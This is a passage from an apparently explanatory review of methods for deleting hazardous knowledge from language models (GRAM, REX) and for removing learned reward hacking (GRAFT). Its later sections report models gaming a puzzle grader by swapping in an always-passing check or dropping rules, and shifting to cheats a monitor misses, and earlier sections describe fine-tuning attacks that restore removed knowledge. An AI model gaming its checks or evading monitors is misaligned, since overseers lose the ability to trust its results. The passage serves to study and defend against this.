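The ratio also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. A customer without the cybersecurity module would therefore get a model that predicts security papers as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training. Filtering can't do much better if the model can learn most of the subject from the general text, as presumably happened here.

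### Where LoRA did as well

LoRA was slightly better than GRAM at removing the special subjects and at resisting fine-tuning. This makes sense because deleting an adapter returns exactly the frozen model, which never trained on the special text, so removal doesn't depend on the knowledge having stayed in the adapter.

In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers tried GRAM with low-rank adapters and fine-tuning with small MLPs. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on whether the removable part was an adapter or an MLP.

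GRAM outperformed LoRA when several modules were active at once, although it had never trained with more than one on. With all four active, its ratio was 0.95 on virology and 0.90 on general text, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for LoRA with all four adapters. Combining modules still lowered GRAM's ratio on general text, which was 0.96 with only the virology module active. A single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of the four modules, while filtering would need a run for each.

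### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, using more text for larger models. They kept the virology module and removed the other three. The table gives the average compute ratio on the three removed subjects, before and after the same fine-tuning attack.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 | 0.65 → 1.02 |
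| 800 million | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

All three methods removed more in larger models. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which any text can teach, while a larger model's further progress on a subject depends more on text about that subject.

The growing resistance to fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker always had half a million tokens per subject while the baseline's training text grew with the model. I calculate from the paper's figures that the attacker's text was about a fifth of the baseline's text on each subject at 50 million parameters, but about 0.2% at 5 billion. An attacker whose budget grew in proportion might do much better.

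The ratio is also relative to a baseline that improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A 5-billion-parameter model with a ratio of 0.42 matches a large baseline 42% of the way through a long training run, and by then that baseline may already be better at cybersecurity than a fully trained small model. A falling ratio therefore doesn't show that a model knows too little to help with an attack.

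The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's ratio on virology, the retained subject, also jumped to 1.51 at 5 billion parameters. The researchers had fixed the flaw in combining gradients for that run but still gave the modules extra text, so they treat the jump as an anomaly.

### Training with half the labels missing

In a separate test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM switched on and trained every module on this half, relying on absorption to concentrate each subject in its own module.

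| Method | General text | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed the most, but fine-tuning cut its lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. Much of the extra removal was therefore shallow. Part of the knowledge seems to have remained in the core and become usable without the modules after a little training.

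The labels were also missing at random, but a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as virology written in unusual terms. A module that never trains on labelled examples of such text may absorb less of it.

### No use in products yet

The researchers haven't tested how GRAM interacts with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is a serious gap because that training could spread knowledge from the modules into the core or make the core depend on the modules. Like Shilov's group, the researchers measured only loss.

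According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production models uses GRAM, and the company isn't sure any ever will. It currently controls access with safeguards instead. In September 2026 it released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations with different levels of safeguards. Fable's extra safeguards limit what it will do in areas such as biology, but don't remove knowledge from its weights.

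### Moving knowledge into removable experts

GRAM has to be part of training from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents REX, a method intended to get the same result with existing models. REX works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run.

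REX moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and then deletes them:

1. *Copy*: in each layer, find the eight experts that the router picks much more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add copies of them as new experts, and scale down the outputs of the originals.
2. *Move*: continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text can't use them. Two extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
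3. *Delete*: remove the new experts, then apply RMU to disrupt whatever hazardous knowledge is left.

The researchers tested this on three models with 128 to 256 experts per layer. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
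|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Deletion and RMU, fine-tuning with the new experts put back, second deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

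Deletion alone removed only part of the knowledge, and in Gemma very little. Deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 left its score at 64.3%, compared with 78.9% after deleting the same number of random original experts, so the new experts did hold specific knowledge. But each model could still answer most of the questions without them.

Jin and colleagues emphasise a larger number, the 48.4-point drop in Qwen's score from deleting the new experts. They measured that drop *after* RMU had disrupted the rest of the model. Before RMU, deleting the same experts lowered the score by 18.9 points. The experts and the rest of the model had apparently stored much of the same knowledge, like the two units that each supported skill A in the toy network, so the deletion looks far more effective once RMU has disrupted the other source.

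The fine-tuning results are the strongest part of the paper. Ordinary training unrelated to biology almost completely undid RMU when it was used alone. REX held up much better, but its best figures require the developer to put the deleted experts back, fine-tune the whole model so that any biology it picks up goes into them, and then delete them again.

A customer who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The closest test to that situation is fine-tuning after deletion, which brought Qwen's score back up to 63.0%. An attacker would also use biology texts, which the fine-tuning data deliberately left out. The removal lasted better on cybersecurity, where the three models scored between 27% and 34% after the full procedure.

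REX also removed a lot of harmless biology. Ten subjects in biology and health make up 15% of the general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the points the models lost on it. In Intern-S2, accuracy on those subjects was 68.2% after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. Accuracy on all the other subjects differed by only one point. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that deletion removes knowledge, whereas RMU only suppresses answers. They may be right, but the loss would probably make the model less useful for medicine.

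### Deleting what a model learned by cheating

The second study from October applies gradient routing to a tendency called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so models sometimes learn to cheat. Developers can use a monitor to detect and penalise cheating, but it misses some kinds, and the penalty then teaches the model to cheat in the ways the monitor misses.

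*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes leaving the score unchanged and using the monitor only to decide which parameters learn. The method, GRAFT, freezes an existing model and adds two equal-sized sets of new neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, with a doubled gradient. Both adapters learn from all other attempts. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. In the main version, the retain adapter also trains alone on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that it works without the forget adapter.

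The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and return both the expression and the program that checks it. It received full reward if the expression passed the returned check. It could therefore cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first of these three tricks.

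Penalising flagged attempts eliminated that trick, but the model then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the deletion, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before training, and solved 79% of puzzles honestly, up from 60%. A control with the same adapters but no routing still cheated about 22% of the time, so deleting half of the new neurons wasn't enough without routing to control what they learned.

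This experiment provides little evidence about whether the deletion removes cheating that the monitor misses, because the model never took up the other tricks. The first trick already earned full marks, and without a penalty the model had no incentive to find others. Preventing a behaviour from forming is useful, but it doesn't show that the deletion can remove one that has already formed.

Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model test this better. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and got a bonus for needless words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught all of these words except "indeed", so penalties taught the model to use "indeed" constantly. With GRAFT, models in some of the tasks learned both detectable and undetectable tricks, and deleting the forget adapter greatly reduced both. The forget adapter had apparently also learned some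 of the cheating that the monitor missed.

These tests didn't isolate the effect of routing, because the researchers also penalised flagged attempts whenever they trained the retain adapter alone. GRAFT often did worse than penalties at the intended task, partly because useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter. In one variant of a sorting task, the model cheated every time, so it had no honest attempts to learn from.

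The largest test trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings each cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, so GRAFT had little advantage.

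A score of zero is odd for a method meant to delete what training added, because the untrained model readily cheated when told to. The retain adapter must have learned something that makes the model ignore the instruction to cheat. The frozen model underneath is unchanged and can presumably still write a check that always passes, so GRAFT has removed the tendency to cheat but not the ability.

### Models that keep learning

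All of these methods assume that a model's knowledge stays roughly as the developer left it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Roland and colleagues' post asked whether GRAM remains useful once models can learn continually and work out whatever they are missing. The same objection applies to data filtering.

The reply mainly addresses knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt, as in the tiger example. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for prompts containing large amounts of virology and intervene before the model answers. Supplying and processing millions of tokens of virology also costs more than asking a model that already contains that knowledge.

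I find this convincing for models behind a company's interface, but much less convincing against the harder version of the objection. A model that updates its own weights as it works might learn virology gradually from many harmless tasks, with no single prompt that a monitor could flag. A better reasoner also needs less information to work out what was deleted, so the protection should weaken as models improve, even if the deletion was perfect.

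REX suggests a partial answer, since a developer could keep the removable experts while a model learns and delete them again before each release. This would work only for learning that the developer controls, and only if the router detects hazardous material in unfamiliar forms.
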